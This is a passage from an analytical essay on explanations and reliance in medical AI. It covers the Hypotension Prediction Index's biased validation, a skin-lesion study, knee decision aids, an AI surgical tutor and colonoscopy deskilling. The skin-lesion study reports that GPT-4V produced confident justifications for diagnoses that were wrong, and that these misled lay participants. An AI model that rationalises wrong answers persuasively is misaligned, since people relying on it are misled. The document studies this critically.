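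Suppose the index reaches 90, the second screen shows a high stroke volume variation, and the anaesthetist gives fluid. That may well be the right treatment, because the variation is evidence about the patient regardless of what produced the 90. But the high variation does not confirm the warning, because both figures come from the same pressure wave, and a blood clot or air bubble in the line could distort both.

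These separate hints may be more useful for choosing a treatment than a faithful explanation of the score, which would describe the model rather than the patient. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that faithful explanations have this limit even when the model is perfectly reliable. If the index rises mainly because MAP is already fairly low, a faithful explanation would list the current MAP, but the anaesthetist would still need to find out why it was low.

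### The missing borderline pressures

In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) questioned the index's accuracy without knowing its formula. In the original validation, the index appeared at one threshold to predict more than 60% of hypotensive events five minutes ahead with practically no false alarms. The researchers doubted that anyone could predict hypotension with such certainty, since an unexpected bleed during surgery can lower blood pressure at any moment.

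They found a likely cause in the published description of how the developers chose their data. For each hypotensive event, the developers took a reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the MAP was at that time. For a non-event, they looked for a 30-minute period in which MAP stayed above 75 and took the reading at its midpoint. Every reading below 75 in the data therefore came before hypotension. The data could not include a reading of 70 from a patient whose MAP rose to 80 fifteen minutes later, although this can happen in real surgery.

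An invented set of 100 readings shows the effect. Twenty came before hypotension and 80 did not. The prediction rule sounds an alarm whenever MAP is below 75.

| | All readings | Without the borderline non-events |
|---|---|---|
| MAP below 75, hypotension followed | 14 | 14 |
| MAP below 75, no hypotension followed | 24 | 0 |
| MAP 75 or above, hypotension followed | 6 | 6 |
| MAP 75 or above, no hypotension followed | 56 | 56 |
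| Sensitivity | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Specificity | 56 of 80 (70%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |
| Alarms that were correct | 14 of 38 (37%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |

The rule is the same in both columns. Removing 24 readings turned an alarm that was usually wrong into one that was never wrong, and raised its AUC from 0.70 to 0.85. Enevoldsen and Vistisen obtained a similar result from a larger simulation, in which the AUC of current MAP rose from 0.75 to 0.93, according to the accompanying editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*. The editorial also describes a study of real patients by Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues, in which a similar restriction raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.88 for a simple forecast based on two successive MAP readings.

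The same selection could have damaged the model itself. In the training data, a MAP below 75 perfectly predicted hypotension, so the other features could only make the prediction worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that the index had learned to rely almost entirely on MAP and did little more than rise as the current pressure fell.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen found eight later studies. Three chose their data in the same way, and three more had similarly suspicious results but did not specify how they had chosen the non-events. One study, by Ranucci and colleagues, avoided the problem and found an AUC of only 0.768, though it included just 77 hypotensive events.

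The original paper also compared the index with a weak predictor, the recent change in MAP. As the editorial notes, this measure treats a fall from 100 to 90 the same as a fall from 80 to 70, which is much more worrying. The obvious comparison was with the current MAP, but only one of the eight studies had made it. *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index* (Davies, Vistisen and colleagues, 2020) reported an AUC of 0.926 for the index and 0.807 for MAP. Vistisen later co-wrote the critique, which points out that only the index's curve had the suspicious shape and that the 2020 paper didn't describe its data selection fully enough to explain why.

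### The maker's reply

The maker's staff and outside researchers responded with a reanalysis of 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies. Five of the 14 authors of Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, worked for Edwards by the time it appeared. They applied the original method and then a "forward" one, which starts from each reading and checks whether hypotension follows. The forward method kept the borderline pressures. These are the AUCs:

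| Time before hypotension | Index, original method | Index, forward method | MAP alone, forward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Davies, Sessler and colleagues concluded that the index predicts hypotension well and that its AUC is similar under both methods. The AUC did fall less than the simulation might have suggested. But the two methods involved different tasks, so the first two columns of figures don't cleanly measure the bias. The original method used a reading from exactly 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the event, whereas the forward method counted hypotension at any point in the window, including events that were about to begin and so were easier to predict.

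The last two columns are a fair comparison, and MAP did at least as well as the index at all three times. The differences are too small to show that MAP is better, but the 23 features gave no visible advantage over a number already on the monitor. The abstract's conclusion doesn't mention this.

The reanalysis also found that MAP accounted for 77% of the variation in the index (R² = 0.77). *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a review, cites a study of 100 patients in which the relationship was even closer, with a correlation of 0.99 between the index and simultaneous MAP. Both figures can be right, because the 0.99 reflects only the order of the readings, while R² usually measures how closely they follow a straight line. A score that can't go below 0 or above 100 will depart from a straight line at the ends, so the remaining 23% isn't necessarily the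 contribution of the other features.

Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) maintained their criticism in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*. An updated version of the product, cleared by the FDA (2023), lets anaesthetists set the threshold for hypotension anywhere from 55 to 85 mmHg in steps of 5, but it uses the same core algorithm. On a promotional page, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, Edwards Lifesciences claims that the index predicts hypotension better than MAP and other common measurements, citing a retrospective analysis at two centres.

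### Trials with patients

Supporters of testing could reply that the index should be judged by randomised trials rather than AUCs, just as doctors accept drugs because such trials show that patients benefit. By 2022 the index had been tested in four randomised trials. Three of them, with 267 patients in total, found less hypotension when anaesthetists used the index, and the largest, with 214 patients, found no difference.

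According to the review *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the researchers who ran the largest trial suggested that anaesthetists had not acted on the alerts, because the warning came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or they simply ignored the warning. This fits Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's reply to London. A more accurate prediction helps patients only if doctors respond to it well, so accuracy alone can't show that a black box is better for patients.

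More recent trials have mostly found less hypotension with the index. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* describes a trial that analysed 96 women having planned caesarean sections. The main measure combined how far and how long MAP was below 65 mmHg, averaged over time. It was 0.24 mmHg with the index and 1.67 mmHg without it. Women in the index group also had less nausea and vomiting.

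*Year in Review 2025* summarises a lung surgery trial by Habicher and colleagues that combined the index with a set treatment procedure. When the score reached 70, anaesthetists gave fluid if stroke volume variation was high, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat if the heart was pumping too little, and a drug to narrow the blood vessels if the pumping was adequate but the pressure was still low. Patients in the index group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension. Kidney injury was no rarer, with 5 cases among 75 patients against 3 among 71, but these numbers are too small to rule out a benefit or a harm.

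The patients may have benefited from the procedure, or from an anaesthetist who paid closer attention to their blood pressure, rather than from the prediction. A German trial in major facial surgery, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, was better designed to separate these effects. It compared usual care, a treatment procedure without the index, and the procedure with the index. But with about 25 patients planned for each group, it could detect only large differences.

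Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that an ordinary alarm at a MAP of 75 might work as well as the index. An earlier trial of 1,598 patients found no benefit from additional alarms for low blood pressure, but those sounded only after the pressure had fallen too far. The most informative trial would give both groups the same treatment procedure, triggered by the index in one group and by a MAP of 75 in the other. It would also have to check for harm from unnecessary treatment, since patients in the index group of one early trial spent more time with high blood pressure. Even a clear reduction in hypotension wouldn't show that patients recover better, because researchers don't yet know to what extent hypotension causes the complications that accompany it.

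### How knowing the ingredients improves the test

The history of the index weakens London's argument in one respect. He assumes that doctors know how accurate the black box is, but the published figures for the index were unreliable for several years. When researchers later made a fair comparison in a large group, the alternative that anyone could understand was just as accurate, so preferring it would not have been a lethal prejudice.

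Ghassemi and her co-authors could fairly answer that this was bad testing, and that they had asked for something better. A better test, not an explanation, also showed that MAP was as good as the index. But researchers had to know which test to run. Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew that MAP was among the candidate features and how the developers had chosen the readings, which was enough to identify the missing comparison. Similarly, if a new painkiller turned out to be mostly paracetamol, a trial against a placebo would still show that it worked, but doctors would want a trial against paracetamol before paying more for it.

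Defenders of explanations can cite the finding that the index closely mirrors MAP as an example of a useful approximate explanation. The finding doesn't reproduce the formula or account for what the other features contribute, but it lets an anaesthetist roughly predict the index and gives hospitals a reason to ask what they are paying for.

An explanation beside each alarm would probably have revealed less. If the screen had listed "current MAP: 71" as the main reason for a warning, the explanation would have been faithful, and any anaesthetist would have found it plausible, since a patient at 71 is closer to 65 than a patient at 90 is. But it would not have shown that the developers had left out the patients who were at 71 and recovered. An anaesthetist who saw the same reason at every alarm might eventually have wondered what the index added, but finding the error required reading how the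 data had been chosen.

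## Patients: explanations that persuade and decision aids that advise

Patients must agree to an operation, but they usually can't check an AI's reasons against years of training, as an anaesthetist can with the reason for an alarm. Software now advises patients directly, through chatbots at home and decision aids that set out the treatment options before a consultation. The most detailed evidence here on how people without medical training respond to an AI's reasons comes from research using photographs of skin.

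### Moles and melanomas

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and the main figures DHInsights reports for the journal version in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the earlier preprint.

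After a short lesson on the warning signs, each participant judged 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right about ten of them. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs or a written explanation. On average, the advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each display, in percentage points.

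| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People who saw the written explanation gained the most from correct advice and lost the most from wrong advice. They did best overall because the AI was right on five photographs in six, although the overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant. If people relied on a less accurate AI to the same extent, these figures imply that the written explanation would leave them worse off than the answer alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but this is only modest evidence because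 the study made many comparisons.

The written explanations contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote them after being given the photograph and the AI's diagnosis and told to explain the reason for that diagnosis. GPT-4V justified the diagnosis even when it was wrong. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely cited features that were absent, but often relied on ones that were ambiguous or only partly present.

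Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poor written explanations still improved people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than poor heatmaps did. Participants apparently responded more to the text's fluency than to its quality. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have given it a confident tone, so more cautious wording might have persuaded fewer people.

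The similar photographs were one-sided too, because the software chose only images with the diagnosis it had given. Showing the most similar melanoma beside the most similar mole would have given people a better chance of noticing a mistake.

### A harder task for doctors

The study also tested 153 primary care doctors on a different task, naming the disease in each photograph, with dozens of possibilities. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the answer with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, nevertheless reports that clinicians "performed best" with no explanation.

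Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. But doctors who are right about one case in nine have very few correct answers to lose. A doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice without changing their score.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors is more informative. The share of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. However, Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. That includes anyone who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer, so the measure partly reflects skill. This also makes it less surprising that deferential participants had done worse before they saw any advice.

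Written explanations seemed to help doctors judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written explanations. This could be a benefit even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for a second opinion. Among the public, however, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

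Some participants saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement. Among doctors who received written explanations, deference to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. This figure is very uncertain because dividing 153 doctors among four displays and two orders left only about 19 in each group. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy for either doctors or the public.

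### What carries over to surgery

The experiment shows that a reason can persuade people without telling them anything about how the AI reached its answer. This probably applies to surgical patients too, who may have even less to check the reason against. The participants could look at the mole, whereas Mrs Alder can't examine her bowel to see whether a 24% risk of a leak is realistic.

Mrs Alder's position is better in other ways, because she can question her surgeon and take time to decide, while the participants were alone and had to choose between two answers about a stranger's skin. She also has to weigh the risk of a leak against life with a stoma, and there is no correct answer about which she should prefer.

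The doctors' apparent resistance to bad advice is a poor predictor of what surgeons will do. The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours started with more correct answers than those doctors, and wrong advice led them to change some of them.

Predictions about patients' behaviour go further than the evidence. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes people arriving at an appointment convinced by a chatbot, so the doctor must talk them out of a wrong diagnosis as well as find the right one. This is a reasonable concern, but the researchers did not observe any appointments. DHInsights cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which one in three people said they used AI for health advice. People can use a chatbot without relying on it, and neither the poll nor the experiment shows how many patients accept or refuse an operation because of what an AI told them.

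### A decision aid for knee replacement

Knee replacement is well suited to studying patients' decisions because it is rarely urgent and has alternatives, such as physiotherapy, weight loss and injections. About one patient in five gets no meaningful improvement from it. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues tested a decision aid called Joint Insights on patients with advanced arthritis at a clinic in Austin, Texas (*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, 2021).

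All patients received educational material about arthritis and its treatments. Half also answered questions about how much pain relief they wanted, how much recovery they could manage and how much surgical risk they would accept. This group then received a personal report estimating the chance that a knee replacement would help them, the chance that it would leave them no better or worse, and the chance of serious complications. The surgeon received the same report and went through it with the patient.

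*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that the team later ran at the same institution. The analysis included 201 patients, compared with 129 in the first trial.

| Outcome | First trial, with aid | First trial, education only | Second trial, with aid | Second trial, education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
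| Decision process score (out of 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Knee score at last follow-up (out of 100) | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |

The main outcome in both trials was the decision process score, which measures whether patients felt they had a choice, how fully the surgeon discussed the pros and cons, and whether the surgeon asked what they wanted. A good consultation includes these things, but a high score doesn't show that the patient chose the better treatment. The aid was almost bound to raise the score because it asked patients for their preferences and gave them a report to discuss. In the second trial, patients with the aid also regretted their decision less after six to nine months.

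In the second trial, patients who received the aid rated their knee pain and function 22.5 points better at six to nine months, a surprisingly large difference. Extra operations can't account for it. About ten more patients in every hundred had surgery, so even if each had gone from the worst possible score to the best, the group's average would have risen by only about 10 points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to follow their treatment plans. That may be part of the explanation, but the patients and surgeons knew who had received the aid, and the first trial found a relative improvement of only 4.9 points.

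Neither trial found a statistically significant effect on the number of operations. Across both trials, however, 41 of 170 patients with the aid had a knee replacement, compared with 22 of 160 without it. If the aid had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The aid may therefore lead more people to have surgery, though the trials can't show whether the extra operations were good choices.

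The trials also can't show what the AI contributed. The comparison group received neither the personal estimate nor the questions about preferences, and the questions alone could have produced much of the benefit. Separating the two effects would require a third group that answered the questions but received no estimate. In the second trial, one of the two surgeons had helped to develop the aid and knew which patients were using it. He reported no personal financial interest, but his university had a royalty agreement with the company that supplied it.

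Trials of another personalised aid for knee replacement had mixed results, according to the second Austin paper. Bansback and colleagues found that the aid improved decisions, mainly by increasing patients' knowledge. In a further trial, the same team found no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction, quality of life or patients' expectations. They suggested that patients and doctors in a busy surgical clinic may not have had enough time to use it.

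Measuring whether an estimate changes people's minds is a more direct way to study reliance. *Evaluating willingness for surgery using the SMART Choice (Knee) patient prognostic tool* (Zhou, Weeden and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned trial of this kind at the University of Melbourne. The tool needs no X-rays or blood tests, so patients can use it without a clinician. The equivalent evidence for the Austin aid would be whether patients with poor predicted results chose surgery less often than those with good ones.

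### Did the aid explain its estimates?

The report gave patients probabilities, but neither paper describes it explaining why a patient received a particular figure. The 2021 paper mentions a display of how results vary with factors that patients can change. This might partly explain a patient's figure, but it could mislead in the same way as the smoking switch that some doctors wanted in MySurgeryRisk.

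*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Shared Decision Making*, a review, pointed out that the 2021 paper didn't describe how the model was developed or how well it performed. The 2025 paper gives more detail. The model combines regression with gradient boosting, which Prescience also used, and was trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had knee replacements. Its inputs include age, weight, smoking, other illnesses, the X-ray grade, mental health and recent hospital visits. It had an AUC of 0.77 for predicting benefit and 0.72 for complications. These figures don't show whether about 70% of patients given a 70% chance of benefit do benefit. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that no peer-reviewed paper describes the model's development and testing.

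Like POTTER, the model learned only from people who had surgery, so it can't estimate how a patient's knee would do with physiotherapy. A patient might see a personal estimate of 70% for surgery beside general information about exercise, and the apparent precision could make surgery seem better supported. The team hopes to add predictions for non-surgical treatments.

The 2025 paper calls the estimates "digital twins", meaning virtual copies of a patient that can be updated with new data. The name is too grand for a few probabilities calculated from a questionnaire and a medical record. A patient told that the hospital had tried the operation on their digital twin would badly misunderstand what the software had done.

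### What patients want to know

In most of the research on surgical AI described so far, researchers questioned surgeons rather than patients. One exception is a preprint by Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues, *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*. The researchers interviewed operating theatre staff and also held two focus groups with patients in 2023 and 2024. The patients watched a demonstration of GoNoGoNet, which marks safe and dangerous areas on the video during gallbladder removal, then discussed its benefits and risks, what surgeons should disclose, and trust.

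Both the patients and the surgeons worried that surgeons might rely on the software too much. Evidence of what surgeons do when GoNoGoNet's colours are wrong would be relevant to this worry, but an account of how the software chooses its colours would not address it. One surgeon instead wanted to know how the developers had trained the algorithm, on which data, and how they had validated it.

The focus groups are far too small to show what patients in general want. They included eight patients according to the abstract but six according to the results section. The patients were volunteers from a research database, and only 6% of those approached took part. The knee trials had no such trouble with recruitment, and only 17 people declined to join the first. Jayakumar and colleagues take this as a sign that patients from many backgrounds want to participate in decisions about their health, but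 it doesn't show whether they want to hear about the AI.

### What reasons add to consent

Informed consent requires a surgeon to tell the patient about the risks and benefits of an operation and about the alternatives, including no operation. An AI can provide a numerical estimate of a risk or benefit. The reasons behind the estimate are useful if they reveal another option, show that the estimate is unreliable or let the patient correct it.

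Patients can correct mistakes that software and surgeons would miss. The knee model, for example, counts visits to the emergency department. A man who went twice last year, once with a cut hand and once with a broken wrist, could point out that neither visit helps much to predict how he would recover from knee surgery. To do this, he needs to see what information the model used about him, but not how much weight it gave each item. A list of inputs is easy to provide accurately, even for a black-box model.

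A reason for a high risk score might also suggest an alternative. If a patient's smoking raises the risk of complications, the surgeon can offer to postpone the operation while the patient tries to quit. But the evidence that quitting helps has to come from research on people who quit, not from the score.

Sometimes the reason shows that the figure is wrong for this patient, as when theatre 6 raised Mrs Alder's score. Her surgeon should find this out before talking to her. She has the least training of anyone involved, so she should not be asked to judge whether the model used a sensible input.

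The case is harder when the screen lists albumin and steroids but nobody has tested whether they produced the score. Mrs Alder's surgeon could say several things that sound similar but need different evidence.

| What the surgeon might say | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| "The software puts your risk of a leak at 24%." | The software gave this figure |
| "About 24 in 100 patients with your score have a leak." | Tests on similar patients found this rate |
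| "Steroids slow healing, which worries me." | Medical research supports this, whatever the software used |
| "The software gave you 24% because you take steroids." | Someone has tested the explanation against the model |
| "Your risk will fall if you stop taking steroids." | Studies of patients who stopped before surgery found this |

If the software's explanation hasn't been tested, the surgeon can still honestly tell Mrs Alder the software's figure and explain why steroids are a concern, but can't support the claim that the steroids produced the figure. If she asks why her score is so high, the surgeon can truthfully say only that they don't know, and that the listed factors are an untested explanation generated by the software.

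One objection is that this demands more candour about software than about anything else in medicine. Surgeons don't explain how a laboratory measures albumin, and Mrs Alder doesn't need an explanation of feature attribution either. But if her surgeon switched from a join to a stoma because of the 24%, she might want to know that, and to ask how well the software has done with patients like her. Her surgeon can tell her both without explaining the model.

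Leaving out the reasons wouldn't remove the risk of undue influence. In the skin experiment, a wrong answer from the AI lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 points even without an explanation. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Surgeons could similarly ask patients what matters to them before showing them an estimate, as the knee aid did. The experiment found no effect of order on final accuracy, but asking first is still sensible because the surgeon learns what the patient wants before the estimate can influence the answer.

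Patients have to consent to AI guidance before the operation, when nobody knows what the software will advise. The surgeon can describe what it displays, how researchers have tested it and who makes the final decision. One surgeon interviewed by Lia and colleagues called GoNoGoNet "an added layer of safety", which might reassure a patient. But a surgeon shouldn't promise to catch the software's mistakes, because surgeons accepted most of the wrong incisions that a mock AI suggested.

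## Trainees: an AI tutor that says what went wrong

Surgical trainees are still learning what they would need to know to check an AI's reasons, and AI may teach them some of it. *The Virtual Operative Assistant* (Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI tutor built at McGill University in Montreal. After a trainee removes a brain tumour on a simulator, the software rates the attempt as skilled or novice and shows which measures the trainee fell short on. Like SAIS, it judges technique and does not advise on treatment.

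### Four measures out of 270

On the simulator, the trainee's dominant hand holds an aspirator, which breaks up the tumour and sucks it out. The other hand holds bipolar forceps, which move tissue aside and seal bleeding vessels. The goal is to remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy brain as possible.

Mirchi and colleagues recorded 50 people doing this. They classed 28 as skilled (neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents) and 22 as novices (junior residents and medical students). A program searched 270 measures of each performance and picked four that together separated the two groups: the maximum force on the forceps, the rate of bleeding, the average distance between the instrument tips, and the average acceleration of the forceps.

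The resulting model classified 92% of the participants correctly when the team tested it on each person after training it on all the others. It labelled all the skilled participants correctly but also labelled four novices as skilled. The 92% is probably too high, because the team seems to have chosen the measures using data from the same 50 people.

### How movements become a rating

The model is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the straight boundary that best separates two groups. It first converts each measure to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the training data. It then multiplies each z-score by a weight and adds up the results:

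score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here w is a measure's weight, z is the trainee's z-score on it, and b is a constant that shifts the boundary. A positive score means skilled and a negative one means novice. All four weights are negative, so a lower value on any measure raises the score.

Suppose a medical student, Ms Dean, has just finished an attempt. For brevity, the example uses three of the four measures and sets b to zero. The weights are rounded from the published ones, and the other figures are invented.

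| Measure | Ms Dean | Average (standard deviation) | z-score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between tips | 10 mm | 15 mm (5) | −1.0 | −1.49 | +1.49 |
| Maximum forceps force | 0.8 N | 0.5 N (0.25) | +1.2 | −0.60 | −0.72 |
| Bleeding rate | 6 mm³/s | 5 mm³/s (2) | +0.5 | −0.51 | −0.26 |

The total is +0.51, so the model rates her as skilled. If she had used average force, her score would have been exactly 0.72 higher, whatever her other results. The contributions are guaranteed to be faithful because the model adds them up to produce the score. SHAP would give the same contributions with the average participant as the baseline, since the order in which inputs are added makes no difference in a linear model. SAIS's highlights, by contrast, came from a separate module and were less reliable for some groups of surgeons than for others.

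Ms Dean was rated "skilled" because she kept her instruments so close together that this outweighed her excessive force and bleeding, a weakness that Mirchi and colleagues acknowledge. The tutor therefore also shows each measure separately, in green if it is better than average and in red if it is worse. She must get both safety measures, force and bleeding, into the green before she can move on to the movement measures, so she would have to repeat the operation despite her rating.

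Some of the feedback reflects human decisions instead of the model. The distance between the tips has by far the largest weight in the model, but the feedback teaches safety first because neurosurgeons advised it. The feedback on individual measures also omits the constant b, which could move a borderline trainee from one class to the other. Green is a modest standard, since nearly half of the people used to calculate the average were novices.

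Even if the tutor explains its rating accurately, the rating may not measure good surgery. None of the four measures records how much tumour the trainee removed, so a student who held the instruments close together and barely touched the brain would get an excellent score. Mirchi and colleagues say that trainees might learn to "cheat" the algorithm and only appear skilled.

### The trial against expert teaching

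Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, randomly assigned 70 medical students to the AI tutor, a remote human instructor or no feedback. Each student did five practice operations with breaks for feedback, then a longer, more realistic one. A second McGill program, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), scored every operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Experts who did not know which group each student was in also rated videos of the realistic operation.

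| | AI tutor | Remote instructor | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEMS score, first practice | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
| ICEMS score, fifth practice | 0.14 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| Experts' rating, realistic operation (out of 7) | 4.63 | 4.40 | 3.86 |

The AI tutor was far better than the instructors at raising ICEMS scores, which the instructors did not improve. The differences between the groups in the experts' overall ratings were not statistically significant. Fazlollahi and colleagues point out that each assessment favours one group. The AI tutor taught four of the 16 measures behind the ICEMS score, and the instructors did not know what they were. The instructors taught all six of the categories that the experts rated. Teaching to the test doesn't fully explain the AI tutor's advantage, though, because eight measures that it had not taught also improved.

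The instructors were senior residents who taught over a video link from a script because of the pandemic. A later trial of 97 trainees, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, compared real-time feedback from an AI with teaching in person. Similarly, the AI group had a higher composite score, but experts rated the two groups about the same (4.30 and 4.11). The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies with 268 participants and found, with low certainty, that AI tutoring raised experts' ratings by 0.20 points.

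### What the feedback left out

The McGill team then went back to the recordings to see what else had changed. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the 23 students who had used the AI tutor with the 23 who had received no feedback, and used 14 neurosurgeons as a benchmark. Fifty-two measures that the tutor had not taught changed significantly in the AI group but not in the group without feedback.

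Some of these changes were improvements. Students who had used the tutor damaged less healthy brain than those without feedback, and matched the neurosurgeons on this measure. But at the end of training, they moved their dominant hand more slowly than the students without feedback, by nearly half of the neurosurgeons' average speed. They also removed tumour more slowly, by about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate. The students without feedback had sped up with practice, while the tutor group did not speed up significantly.

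The team tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, so around nine would have appeared to change by chance. The gaps in hand speed and tumour removal are more reliable, with p-values below 0.001.

Slowing down may not be bad for a beginner who is causing less damage. The experts who watched the videos rated the AI group's economy of movement higher than the untaught students'. But Ms Dean could not have learned from the tutor that she was becoming slow, because its feedback correctly covered the measures in her rating and those did not include speed of tumour removal. A trainee can improve on everything a faithful explanation lists and still get worse at something it omits.

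The direction of the advice may have contributed. Every weight was negative, so the tutor could only tell students to reduce force, bleeding, distance or acceleration. ICEMS, which the team later used as a tutor in its own right, can also tell a student to apply more force with the forceps.

### A human teacher with the AI's data

An instructor watching the whole operation can notice what the software leaves out. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues tested a combination of the two in a randomised trial, *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (JAMA Surgery, 2025). ICEMS monitored 87 medical students as they operated and registered an error when a student strayed more than one standard deviation from the expert benchmark for over a second. One group then heard a scripted sentence from the computer, such as advice to keep the instruments closer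 together. In the second group, a neurosurgical resident read out the same sentence. In the third, a resident saw the same alert but gave advice in their own words.

On a realistic operation without feedback, trainees taught by the computer's voice averaged −0.35, those taught by the scripted resident −0.32, and those given personalised teaching −0.14. The personalised group scored significantly higher than both of the others, although every group was still on the novice side of zero. This group had only one teacher, so the benefit could be due to that resident's talent as much as to the method. ICEMS also produced the scores, and this time no human experts rated the results.

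The personalised group had also been ahead of the computer group in the fifth practice operation. In the sixth, which had no feedback, the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired, but the personalised group was ahead again in the realistic operation, which came later and lasted longer.

In the accompanying commentary, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025) emphasise that a human voice helped even when the words were identical. That was true in the fifth practice operation. They say it also helped in the realistic operation, but the difference there was only 0.03 and not significant.

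Spoken feedback from ICEMS can also be incomplete because the system gives only one instruction at a time, according to a follow-up study, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025). If a student makes several errors at once, the system mentions only the one highest on a fixed list, which starts with injury to healthy tissue and ends with excessive force on the aspirator. Students taught by the computer pressed 1.68 times as hard with the aspirator as those with the personalised teacher. This may be partly because that error is last on the list, though the study didn't test that.

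### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

An AI tutor comments on work the trainee has done, while other AI tools do part of the work, such as outlining the anatomy or marking a suspicious growth. Doctors who rely on such a tool may lose a skill, which is called deskilling, and trainees who have always had the tool may never acquire that skill.

These problems need separate tests. To detect deskilling, researchers can measure the same doctors' unaided work before and after they use the AI. That comparison doesn't work for a skill someone never learned, so researchers would instead have to train one group of beginners with the AI and another without it, then test both groups unaided.

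The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to detect polyps. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

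Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a commentary that called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The measured fall is better supported than the interpretation that deskilling caused it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that nobody randomised the two periods, and that the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some of the fall. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk told reporters that the result had surprised him, and his suggestion that over-reliance was partly to blame was speculation. In a letter replying to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research on automation bias.

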